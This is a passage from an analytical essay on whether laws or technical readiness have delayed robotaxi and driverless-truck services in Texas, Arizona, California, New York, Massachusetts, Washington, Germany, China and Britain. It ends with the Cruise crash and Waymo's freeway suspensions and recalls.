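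In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat. Texas law did not require this, but PACCAR, which makes the trucks, requested it because it was concerned about prototype parts in them. Aurora said that the person was an observer and that the system did not need one, but with someone in the driver's seat the trucks were no longer driverless.

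Federal law contained an obstacle to driverless trucks. When a commercial truck breaks down on a highway, its driver must put warning triangles or flares on the road behind and in front of it within ten minutes. A driverless truck cannot do this. In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused almost two years later. Aurora sued in January 2025, and in October the agency gave the company a temporary waiver.

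Without the waiver, a company might have to station people along its route. Someone driving at 60 miles an hour can cover 10 miles in ten minutes, so each person could look after about 20 miles of road, 10 in each direction, if they set off the moment a truck stopped. Dallas and Houston are about 240 miles apart, so the company would need 12 people on duty at all hours. Hundreds of trucks could share that cost, but it would be far too high for the first five.

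Better software could not have satisfied the rule, because it had nothing to do with how well the trucks drove. That makes it a clearer example of a purely legal burden than most of the permits that car developers complain about. But the rule did not prevent Aurora from launching about five months before it got the waiver. It would mainly have affected how quickly Aurora could add trucks and routes.

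Arizona's experience with trucks is less clear. In December 2021 TuSimple sent a truck 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody in it. Two years later the company was closing its American business. It had boardroom disputes and a federal investigation as well as technical trouble, so its failure is poor evidence about the technology. But the failure does show that a permissive state and a successful first trip are not enough to create a service.

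Driverless trucking was expanding quickly by August 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). Opposition was also growing, and the Teamsters union had just sued California over its new regulations.

### Germany and China

Germany passed a national law for driverless vehicles in 2021 and issued the detailed regulations in 2022. The law lets Level 4 vehicles carry passengers in ordinary traffic without a driver, as long as a remote human "technical supervisor" can switch a vehicle off or approve a maneuver when the vehicle is stuck. The federal vehicle authority must approve the vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area where it will run.

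More than four years after the law took effect, the best-known public projects, in Hamburg and near Frankfurt, still had safety drivers. Volkswagen had planned to start a Hamburg service in 2025 with a system from Argo AI, an American developer it owned jointly with Ford. Both companies stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and Volkswagen had to switch suppliers. The loss of Argo's system explains the Hamburg delay more directly than German law does.

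Still, Germany is a weaker test than Texas. German law allows driverless cars in principle, but a company can't operate them until two authorities have approved its vehicle and its route, which takes time and requires evidence. A developer whose system was ready for both places would probably still pick Texas first.

Chinese cities permitted driverless cars in small steps. When Baidu began paid driverless rides in August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing each allowed five cars, within a limited district and only during the day. Beijing first let developers move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and later out of the car. Wuhan widened the area and the hours as the service grew, and by mid-2024 Baidu had more than 400 cars there.

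The table shows no gap between permission and service in Wuhan because the two arrived together, which does not prove that the law was harmless. The comparison with America is more informative. In October 2025, Baidu provided about as many driverless rides per week as Waymo, although Baidu had worked under close city supervision and Waymo had developed its service under Arizona's more permissive rules. If permission had been the main limit, Waymo should have been far ahead. However, China also backed the industry in other ways, and Baidu's lower vehicle costs may have made up for slower permits.

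### Whether a few open states are enough

The evidence from Arizona and Texas has a serious weakness, because restrictive laws in other states can also keep driverless cars out of these two. Developing a driving system costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and investors may not pay for it unless they expect to sell rides across the whole country. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to develop, and each tenth of the American market would bring in $2 billion of profit before development costs. With every state open, the project earns $20 billion and investors fund it. If only four-tenths of the market is open, it earns $8 billion and they don't. No one then builds a good enough system, so Texas has no driverless cars despite its permissive law, and an observer in Austin would wrongly blame the technology instead of the laws in states such as Massachusetts and New York.

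This could happen, but the history of investment does not fit it well. Waymo raised about $3 billion from outside investors in 2020, when most of the country had no driverless service and Waymo's own service was still small. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. These investors evidently bet that enough of the market would open. Texas, Florida and Arizona, which had already allowed driverless cars, together have more than 60 million people, more than Italy.

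Investors who gave up generally did not blame states that were closed to driverless cars. Ford said it left Argo because profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. A company that has just lost a large investment has no obvious reason to hide a complaint about regulation. General Motors did complain about federal rules when it shelved the Origin, but the complaint concerned the design of one vehicle.

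State restrictions on the national market also cannot explain why companies facing that same market progressed at such different speeds. Waymo opened a driverless service more than five years before Tesla did. If every state had been open from the start, investors might have funded more competitors or given Waymo more money, which could have saved a year or two. It is much less plausible that this would have eliminated most of the delay between the Texas act and Tesla's first unsupervised rides.

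Truck developers have a stronger argument than robotaxi companies such as Waymo that permission from Texas alone is of little use. A robotaxi service can be viable within one city, so a ban in Boston doesn't affect cars in Phoenix. A long-haul truck needs permission from every state on its route, and a ban in any one of them can make the whole trip impossible without a human driver.

States that don't allow driverless cars also hold back deployment more once the cars work. Mark Fagan, who studies the regulation of driverless cars at Harvard, held his first symposium on them in 2015. "Ten years later, we are nowhere near the adoption I'd anticipated," he told a Harvard Law School event. But he thought the rides had become really good and really safe, and that the biggest obstacle was now opposition from competing industries. He gave the example of Massachusetts, where taxi and ride-hailing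 drivers had packed a hearing on a bill to allow driverless cars. Andrew Miller, another speaker, agreed that the problem had shifted from technical to legal and regulatory.

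## Places that refused permission or granted it late

Fagan and Miller argue that the remaining obstacle is mainly legal. If they are right, this should be easiest to see in New York, Boston and Washington. Waymo wants to operate in all three, but none of them allows a car to carry passengers without a human driver. California and Britain decided to allow driverless cars but took years to write the rules.

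### New York

New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In 2017 the legislature made an exception for tests, as long as a licensed person sat in the driver's seat and the company carried $5 million of insurance. At first the state police also had to supervise the tests. The exception does not cover driverless service, and New York City requires its own testing permit.

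Waymo received New York City's first permit to test self-driving cars in August 2025. The permit allowed up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a trained employee at the wheel. The city extended it, but it lapsed at the end of March 2026. If all eight cars had driven about 1,000 miles a week, as Waymo's commercial cars do, they would have covered about 250,000 miles by then. Human drivers average about twice that distance between reported crashes, so the tests could not have shown whether the system was ready for Manhattan.

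In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots in the rest of the state. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). She withdrew the plan in February, before legislators had formally considered it, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". Labor unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, which receives funding from Uber, had opposed it. Two Bronx legislators introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

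Mayor Zohran Mamdani has not permanently ruled out driverless cars. According to *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026), he says he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on the rules. Waymo's policy chief, Justin Kintz, replied that some governments "will take more time than others". In September the company was funding a new campaign group whose advisers include a former speaker of the city council and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, but no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

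Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, concluded that the reason for the defeat was "not technical, it is political". This is a fair account of why the law did not change, but it does not show that Waymo could have opened in New York if the law had changed.

Waymo's spending on the campaign is only weak evidence that it was ready to launch. The company spent about $1.1 million lobbying the state in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). That made it the state's ninth-largest lobbying client, but the sum was less than a ten-thousandth of the $16 billion Waymo had just raised, so the lobbying would be worthwhile even if the service were still years away.

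### Massachusetts

Massachusetts has welcomed tests since 2016, when Governor Charlie Baker signed an order to promote them, but it has never allowed driverless service. In the spring of 2026, Governor Maura Healey's administration considered allowing it through a provision of the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the provision would in effect have given companies like Waymo a permit to operate.

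Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, took the driverless-car plan to labor leaders in April and May. They rejected it because it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transportation. The administration then left the plan out of the bill, and neither chamber of the legislature put it back (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*).

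The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft, was one of the groups that objected. Fagan, the Harvard researcher, said that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc", but that policymakers find it hard to choose a direction before they know the total effect on society. The drivers' unions were still campaigning in October. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that they rallied in Cambridge, where several groups told the transportation committee about risks to jobs and safety.

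Paley says the conversations will continue, so Healey may try again. For now, a company that wants to carry passengers in Boston needs someone behind the wheel.

### Washington

The District of Columbia passed a law on self-driving cars early, in 2012, but it requires a human driver who is ready to take control. In March 2025, Waymo announced plans to open there in 2026. In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow driverless service. More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July.

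Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember who was then expected to become the next mayor, opposed passing it that year. "Rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible," she wrote in a statement published as *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Her main reason was that AI was expected to displace workers in a city that already had a jobs crisis, though she also mentioned safety.

Allen's revised bill, dated 9 November, tries to meet the workers' objection directly. According to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, it would

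- give rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the robotaxis, the right to bargain collectively;
- spend part of the fees on retraining drivers who lose their work;
- limit each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800;
- let the city order an operator to stop immediately if its cars pose an imminent threat.

The revision would also cut application and permit fees for a company with the full 200 cars from $6 million to $165,000. If the transportation department misses its deadline for a decision, the application counts as approved. But the council would have to pass another law to raise the 200-car cap. Rogers, a policy advocate, estimates that a third or more of the cars would be off the road at any time for charging, cleaning and repairs. At that rate, no company would have more than about 130 cars in service.

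Rogers thinks paid service is unlikely before 2028 even if the council passes the bill in 2026. The law would need funding in the city's budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. The department would then have 60 days to publish applications for driverless testing and 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Before applying for commercial service, a company would need to test driverless cars in the District for at least 90 days and 75,000 miles. Six cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, could cover that distance in about 90 days, so an experienced developer would spend most of its time waiting for the government.

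### What the opponents want

Opponents of robotaxis give four main reasons: jobs, safety, congestion and local control. A safer car is a good answer only to the second.

Robotaxis threaten drivers' livelihoods more seriously than earlier changes to the taxi business did. Bhairavi Desai, president of New York's Taxi Workers Alliance, called them "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all" (quoted in Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). New York's drivers were also promised that Uber and its rivals would benefit everyone. In 2014, a taxi medallion, the license a yellow cab needs, could cost more than $1 million. After those companies grew, medallions lost most of their value, and many drivers were left with loans they could not repay.

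Passengers may gain more in total than drivers lose, but this doesn't help the drivers unless someone compensates them. The retraining money in Washington's bill is one attempt at compensation. Refusing robotaxis protects drivers more reliably, but it denies passengers the service. Some human drivers refuse blind passengers with service dogs, according to Rodney Stanford, a disability advocate whom Jefferson quotes.

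The unions also raise concerns about safety. Federal investigators are looking into a Waymo car that hit a child near a California school, and the company's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin. Regulators have good reason to ask questions about these incidents, but they also have to weigh them against Waymo's low overall injury rates.

In July 2026 a team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Waymo pointed out serious errors, and the team retracted the report. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than those vehicles, and 87 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. This result is useful because professional drivers are a harder standard than the average motorist. But Waymo's record comes from other cities,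 so the comparison cannot show how its cars would do in Manhattan.

Schwartz rode in about a dozen Waymos in San Francisco and felt completely safe. He still worries about what will happen when ten companies compete in New York, and whether they will all keep to the speed limit as Waymo does. His concern is reasonable because there is little public evidence about the safety of Waymo's rivals.

Congestion is a separate problem. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that replacing the city's busiest for-hire cars with robotaxis would increase traffic, partly because a robotaxi with nowhere to park may keep driving empty. If a robotaxi were empty for 50 percent of its miles and a human-driven car for 40 percent, the robotaxi would drive 2 miles for every mile with a passenger, and the human-driven car about 1.67. The same trips would then produce 20 percent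 more traffic. Better driving software would not necessarily reduce this extra traffic, but a per-mile charge might. Open Plans recommends that the city consider fees, and Washington's bill includes a charge of 7.5 cents per mile.

The fourth reason is who decides. Texas cities have no say over driverless cars, and San Francisco could object to them but not refuse them. In New York, Hochul's plan would have let each city decide whether to allow them.

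Of these four reasons, jobs seem to have mattered most in Massachusetts and Washington, and probably in New York. When the objection is about jobs, better evidence of safety may not make permission more likely, since a more capable robotaxi is a bigger threat to drivers' jobs. These refusals therefore support the claim that law can keep useful machines off the road, but they are poor examples of safety regulation doing so.

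### Was anyone ready?

Washington is the clearest case of a legal delay. Waymo had planned to launch there in 2026, and snow was unlikely to prevent it, since the city gets only about 14 inches a year. Waymo missed some of its early targets in Arizona, but it opened in nine other cities during 2026, so it could probably have started in Washington by the end of that year or soon after. If paid service there begins in 2028, the law will have delayed it by at least a year.

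Boston is harder to judge because Waymo had not validated its system for snow by September 2025. It could still have offered rides for most of the year and suspended them during storms, much as it paused service in San Francisco because of rain and high tides. However, customers might have found such a service unreliable, and the company would have had to pay for idle cars.

Hochul's plan would have allowed self-driving cars in places like Buffalo but not in New York City. Buffalo gets about 95 inches of snow a year, compared with 56 in Denver. If the plan had passed, Waymo might have had permission to operate in Buffalo long before its cars could run there all year.

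Detroit and Philadelphia are better comparisons for Boston and New York. Detroit has snowy winters, and Philadelphia has old, narrow streets and a climate much like New York's. In December 2016 Michigan passed a law allowing driverless ride services, and Pennsylvania allowed driverless cars in 2022. Waymo has tested in Detroit and Philadelphia, but neither was among its 15 cities in the autumn of 2026. Permission was evidently not enough there, so it might not have been enough in Boston or New York either.

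But New York is a much richer market than Philadelphia, and Waymo might have launched there first if the law had allowed it. Waymo might also have spent the rest of 2026 testing in Manhattan if its permit had not lapsed, which makes it harder to separate the technical delays from the legal ones. Through December 2026, the New York and Massachusetts laws had probably delayed service by months rather than years, if at all. If the cars are ready for those streets in 2027, any further delay will be due to the law.

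### California's two agencies

In California, a company needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies, decides whether the cars may carry passengers and whether the company may charge fares.

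The legislature told the DMV in 2012 to write rules for self-driving cars by the start of 2015. The DMV finished the testing rules in time, but its rules for driverless cars did not take effect until April 2018. The commission had no program for paid rides until November 2020.

| What Waymo could do in California | Agency | Date of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | DMV | September 2014 |
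| Test with nobody in the car | DMV | October 2018 |
| Charge for rides with a safety driver | DMV, then the commission | September 2021 and February 2022 |
| Give the public free driverless rides | Commission | November 2022 |
| Charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | Commission | 10 August 2023 |
| Charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco | Commission | 1 March 2024 |

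Waymo applied to the commission in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The city's fire and transport officials objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. The commission postponed its vote twice, then approved Waymo's application and a similar one from Cruise by three votes to one. Waymo waited almost eight months, which is a reasonable estimate of how long the final permit delayed paid service.

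An upper estimate of the delay is about 17 months, counting from March 2022, when Waymo began driverless rides for its employees in San Francisco. This is an upper estimate because a company normally tests with employees before it accepts customers, even where the law doesn't require it. Around Phoenix, Waymo took almost three years to get from its first driverless cars to a service for the general public.

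Waymo could still learn while it waited, because it was allowed to give free driverless rides. It was also cautious after the vote. It kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, ten months after it gained the right to charge. In March 2024 the state permitted it to drive on freeways at up to 65 miles an hour, but it did not offer passengers freeway trips until November 2025, 20 months later.

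The California DMV published its driverless rules more than three years late, but the delay probably mattered less than its length suggests. Waymo did not start driverless rides in San Francisco until 2022, almost four years after the rules took effect. It extended its Arizona service to downtown Phoenix the same year, although Arizona had allowed this since at least 2018. The similar timing suggests that busy city streets were difficult for the system under either state's law.

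The second application went much faster. Waymo asked in January 2024 to charge for rides in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco, and the commission approved the request about six weeks later. By then the commission could consider Waymo's record in San Francisco.

California probably became home to one of the largest robotaxi services despite its demanding permits. Waymo already had its headquarters and many of its engineers there, and the state had two large taxi markets and very little snow. A developer with a good enough system could meet California's requirements, but in New York a developer cannot get permission to run a driverless service, however much testing it does.

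One benefit of statewide permits was that local opponents could not veto the service, so San Francisco's residents had a chance to try it. Sayers cites a 2025 poll by GrowSF, a local political group, in which two-thirds of them supported driverless cars. Some of this support may reflect the kind of people who live in San Francisco, but experience of the cars may have helped too. Residents of a city that refuses robotaxis don't get the chance to change their minds by trying them.

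### Heavy trucks in California

California's rules were much stricter for trucks. The DMV would not issue automated-driving permits for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so developers could not lawfully test a heavy self-driving truck on the state's roads, even with a safety driver aboard and however well the truck drove.

In 2023 and again in 2024, California legislators passed bills that would have required a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks. The Teamsters campaigned for them on grounds of safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that the DMV already had the authority it needed.

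In April 2025 the DMV proposed to lift its own ban on autonomous heavy trucks. The draft required them to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment, ten times as many as for lighter vehicles. Ten trucks that each drove 2,000 miles a week would take almost a year to finish. The DMV revised the draft that December and had issued new regulations by August 2026, when the Teamsters challenged them in court.

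California's bar probably did not delay any driverless freight service during most of the years it was in force. Aurora, the leading developer, did not begin driverless freight in Texas until 2025, although Texas law had long allowed it. If Aurora was not ready to run on a Texas highway in 2020, lifting California's bar that year would not have produced a driverless service in Los Angeles.

California's bar on autonomous trucks prevented testing there, and it may have discouraged companies from designing trucks for the state's mountain passes and crowded port roads. The bar did more harm as the trucks improved. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach send large amounts of freight east toward Arizona and Texas. By 2025 a driverless truck could lawfully carry a load from Dallas to Phoenix, but a human would have had to drive it the rest of the way to the ports.

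### Britain's slow start

Britain has for years allowed tests without a special permit if a safety driver is present, but it needed a new law for driverless service. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland started a review in 2018 and reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average motorist meets, and makes a company legally responsible for how each authorized system drives.

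The Act could not take full effect until the government had written detailed regulations on approving vehicles, licensing operators and investigating incidents. Ministers first aimed to finish by 2026, then moved the date to the second half of 2027. In June 2025 they decided to permit small commercial pilots with no safety driver earlier, from the spring of 2026. A taxi-like pilot also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

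The full system will have taken about nine years from the start of the review, but few of those years delayed a service that was otherwise ready. Waymo did not announce its plans for London until October 2025, and Wayve, the leading British developer, had no driverless service in any country then. The prospect of new rules may even have encouraged both companies to invest in London, because they could see a legal way to launch there.

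The timetable matters more now that Waymo is preparing to carry passengers. The early permits allow a small service to start before the rest of the Act takes effect. Any delay until late 2027 is therefore more likely to limit the size of London's robotaxi fleets than to postpone the first ride.

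## Orders and recalls after failures on the road

A government can also withdraw permission it has already given, as Arizona did after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. The order stops the service, but officials issue it because the car failed. Either lifting the order or fixing the car might bring the service back, so the removal test can't show whether the law or the car was the obstacle.

A state's order has no force in other states, where the company may be running the same software, so it helps to look at what the company does there. If it keeps driving, it evidently thinks the cars are good enough, and the order is keeping them off the road in the first state. If it stops everywhere, it probably had its own reasons, although it may also have been trying to avoid more orders. Cruise stopped everywhere in 2023, and Waymo stopped its freeway service everywhere in 2026.

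### The Cruise crash and the incomplete account

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

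The car dragged her because it was moving to a safe place, as a Level 4 car is supposed to do after a crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

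Cruise met state, federal and city officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but the employees at the meetings did not mention it. They planned to let the officials see it for themselves in a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing the full video. California's DMV said Cruise had shown it only the part before the car moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

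| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission suspends its permission to carry passengers in driverless cars |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise halts driverless service in every other state where it operates |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns |
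| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives and lays off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | The commission approves a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits that it submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
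| 10 December 2024 | General Motors says it will stop funding the robotaxi service |

### Who ended Cruise

Regulators arguably destroyed Cruise. A human driver had caused the first collision. Cruise announced a software change about five weeks after the crash, and estimated that without it, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But California's suspension had no end date, and it stopped Cruise's best-known service, in the city where the company had its headquarters. Cruise, which had been expanding quickly, spent the next year rebuilding while Waymo moved ahead.

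The suspension applied only in California, where Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Texas law still allowed driverless cars, but Cruise stopped running them there too. When General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis more than 13 months after the suspension, Cruise had returned to Dallas, Houston and Phoenix only with people behind the wheel. California's order does not explain why Cruise had not resumed driverless operation in Texas.

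The same two California agencies let Waymo keep carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout the suspension, so general hostility to robotaxis doesn't explain it either. In March 2024 the commission also allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles.

In August 2023, before the crash, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. Vogt later acknowledged that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time.

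The penalties came to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02 percent of what General Motors spent on Cruise, which was too little to matter much financially. GM attributed its decision to the time and money it would need to expand the business and to growing competition. The suspension made both problems worse by setting Cruise back a year.

Cruise's conduct probably did more damage than either the original fault or the regulators. The fault was rare and fixable, and a full account on 3 October might have led to a shorter or narrower suspension. This is uncertain, because the DMV had also concluded that the cars were unsafe. The suspension started the collapse, but Cruise's failure to resume driverless service elsewhere suggests that Cruise or GM had lost confidence in the company's readiness.

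### Waymo's first freeway pause

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's own account of the defect, the company's freeway problems began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

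On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction. In some cases the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, and in others it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by one passenger, who described a car that swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

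This freeway pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) reported that a day earlier Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas. In its filing, Waymo attributes the freeway restriction to its own committee, and the DMV could not have closed freeways in Arizona or Florida, although it later referred to a "prior restriction" after the May incidents without making clear who had imposed it. Both pauses are good evidence that reliability was limiting the service.

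Waymo then changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June according to the filing, but in late July according to press reports. The dates may differ because Waymo first drove there without the public.

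The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, or about 23 million over those 40 days. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, there was one such incident about every 200,000 freeway miles. A small test fleet could easily miss a fault that rare. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision, so they don't appear in Waymo's low crash rates.

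### California closes its freeways to Waymo

Two of the autumn incidents led to California's order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

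On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing on any California freeway without a human driver. It found that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department said this had happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The public did not learn of the order until 17 November.

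To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The DMV will review the evidence and keep the restriction if it finds that deficiencies remain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has not set a date. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets.

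Freeways are in principle simpler than city streets because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. But Matthew Wansley, who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, pointed out that the margin for error is much smaller at freeway speeds. A car has almost seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as it does at 25, and in a construction zone it may be heading toward people on foot. Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman thought the order was firmer than regulators' usual treatment of the industry. Both comments appear in TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*.

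Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of the order, although the DMV has no power there. It continued to test on freeways with trained employees behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The wider pause suggests that Waymo also doubted the cars were ready, but the evidence is weaker than in May, when Waymo stopped within a day of the Bay Area incidents. In November it kept its freeway service running after the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280, and stopped only when the order arrived. The order probably brought the pause forward, but perhaps by only a few days, because the three incidents on 9 November gave Waymo another reason to stop.

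By 30 November Waymo had recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars over the closed-lane problem. It still had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways nationwide as a temporary remedy. If California had lifted its order that day, freeway rides would very likely not have resumed, so the binding constraint at that point was reliability.

The law could become the constraint later, because California must review the next fix before the cars return. Suppose Waymo is satisfied with its software in March 2027 and resumes freeway service in Phoenix and Miami, but California doesn't approve the fix until June. The law would then have delayed freeway service in Los Angeles by about three months. If Waymo waited for California's approval before resuming service anywhere, the law would still have caused a delay, but it would be harder to detect.

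### Recalls that left the cars running

A recall requires a maker to remedy a defect, but it does not necessarily take the vehicles off the road. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so it sometimes finishes the repair before it files the recall.

| Waymo's recall | The fault | The remedy | Did driverless service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | New software, installed before the filing | Yes |
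| Flooded roads, May 2026 | On faster roads, cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop | An interim remedy at the time of filing | Yes, but Waymo later suspended service in four cities |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones at speed | New software, installed by 29 June | Only off the freeways until the cars had the remedy |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars still entered closed lanes | No permanent fix by 30 November | Only off the freeways |
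| Police signals, November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped when police signaled them to | New software, installed before the filing | Yes |

The school-bus fault came from a software update that reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars were designed not to get in the way of buses. After the update, when a car was waiting behind a school bus, its software could wrongly classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another filing by Waymo, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

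The Austin school district complained in a letter that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed 19 incidents, including one in which a Waymo passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district later provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, but two or three more violations followed.

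Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was not legally forced to stop, and it kept operating despite evidence that its cars were still making the dangerous mistake of passing school buses illegally. A suspension would have cost Waymo much more than giving up freeways, because school buses use the ordinary streets its whole service depends on.

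Waymo has kept growing despite these recalls. The recalled fleet grew about 46 percent, from 3,067 cars in the school-bus filing to 4,488 a year later. Most of the repairs did not keep cars out of service, so the number of recalls does not by itself show that regulation is holding robotaxis back.

California now also has ways to punish failures without closing a service. Under its new rules, police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and the company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can draw an electronic boundary around an area and require the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that ignore such a boundary may lose their permits. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles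 Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports penalties for cars that block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

A company can meet these requirements with better software and enough remote staff, so they are a barrier only to a service that can't move its cars out of the way. The requirements could be hard to meet in an emergency like the San Francisco power cut.

### Stopping before an official does

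A company may halt a service voluntarily because it expects an order if it doesn't. Waymo had reason to worry in November, because Arizona and Texas can both suspend driverless operations and NHTSA can demand a recall. Waymo was also trying to persuade New York and Washington to let it operate there, and a video of its car defying the police was unlikely to help. If such fears caused the pause in Phoenix, the law was partly responsible even though no order applied there, and the comparison between states would overstate the role of reliability.

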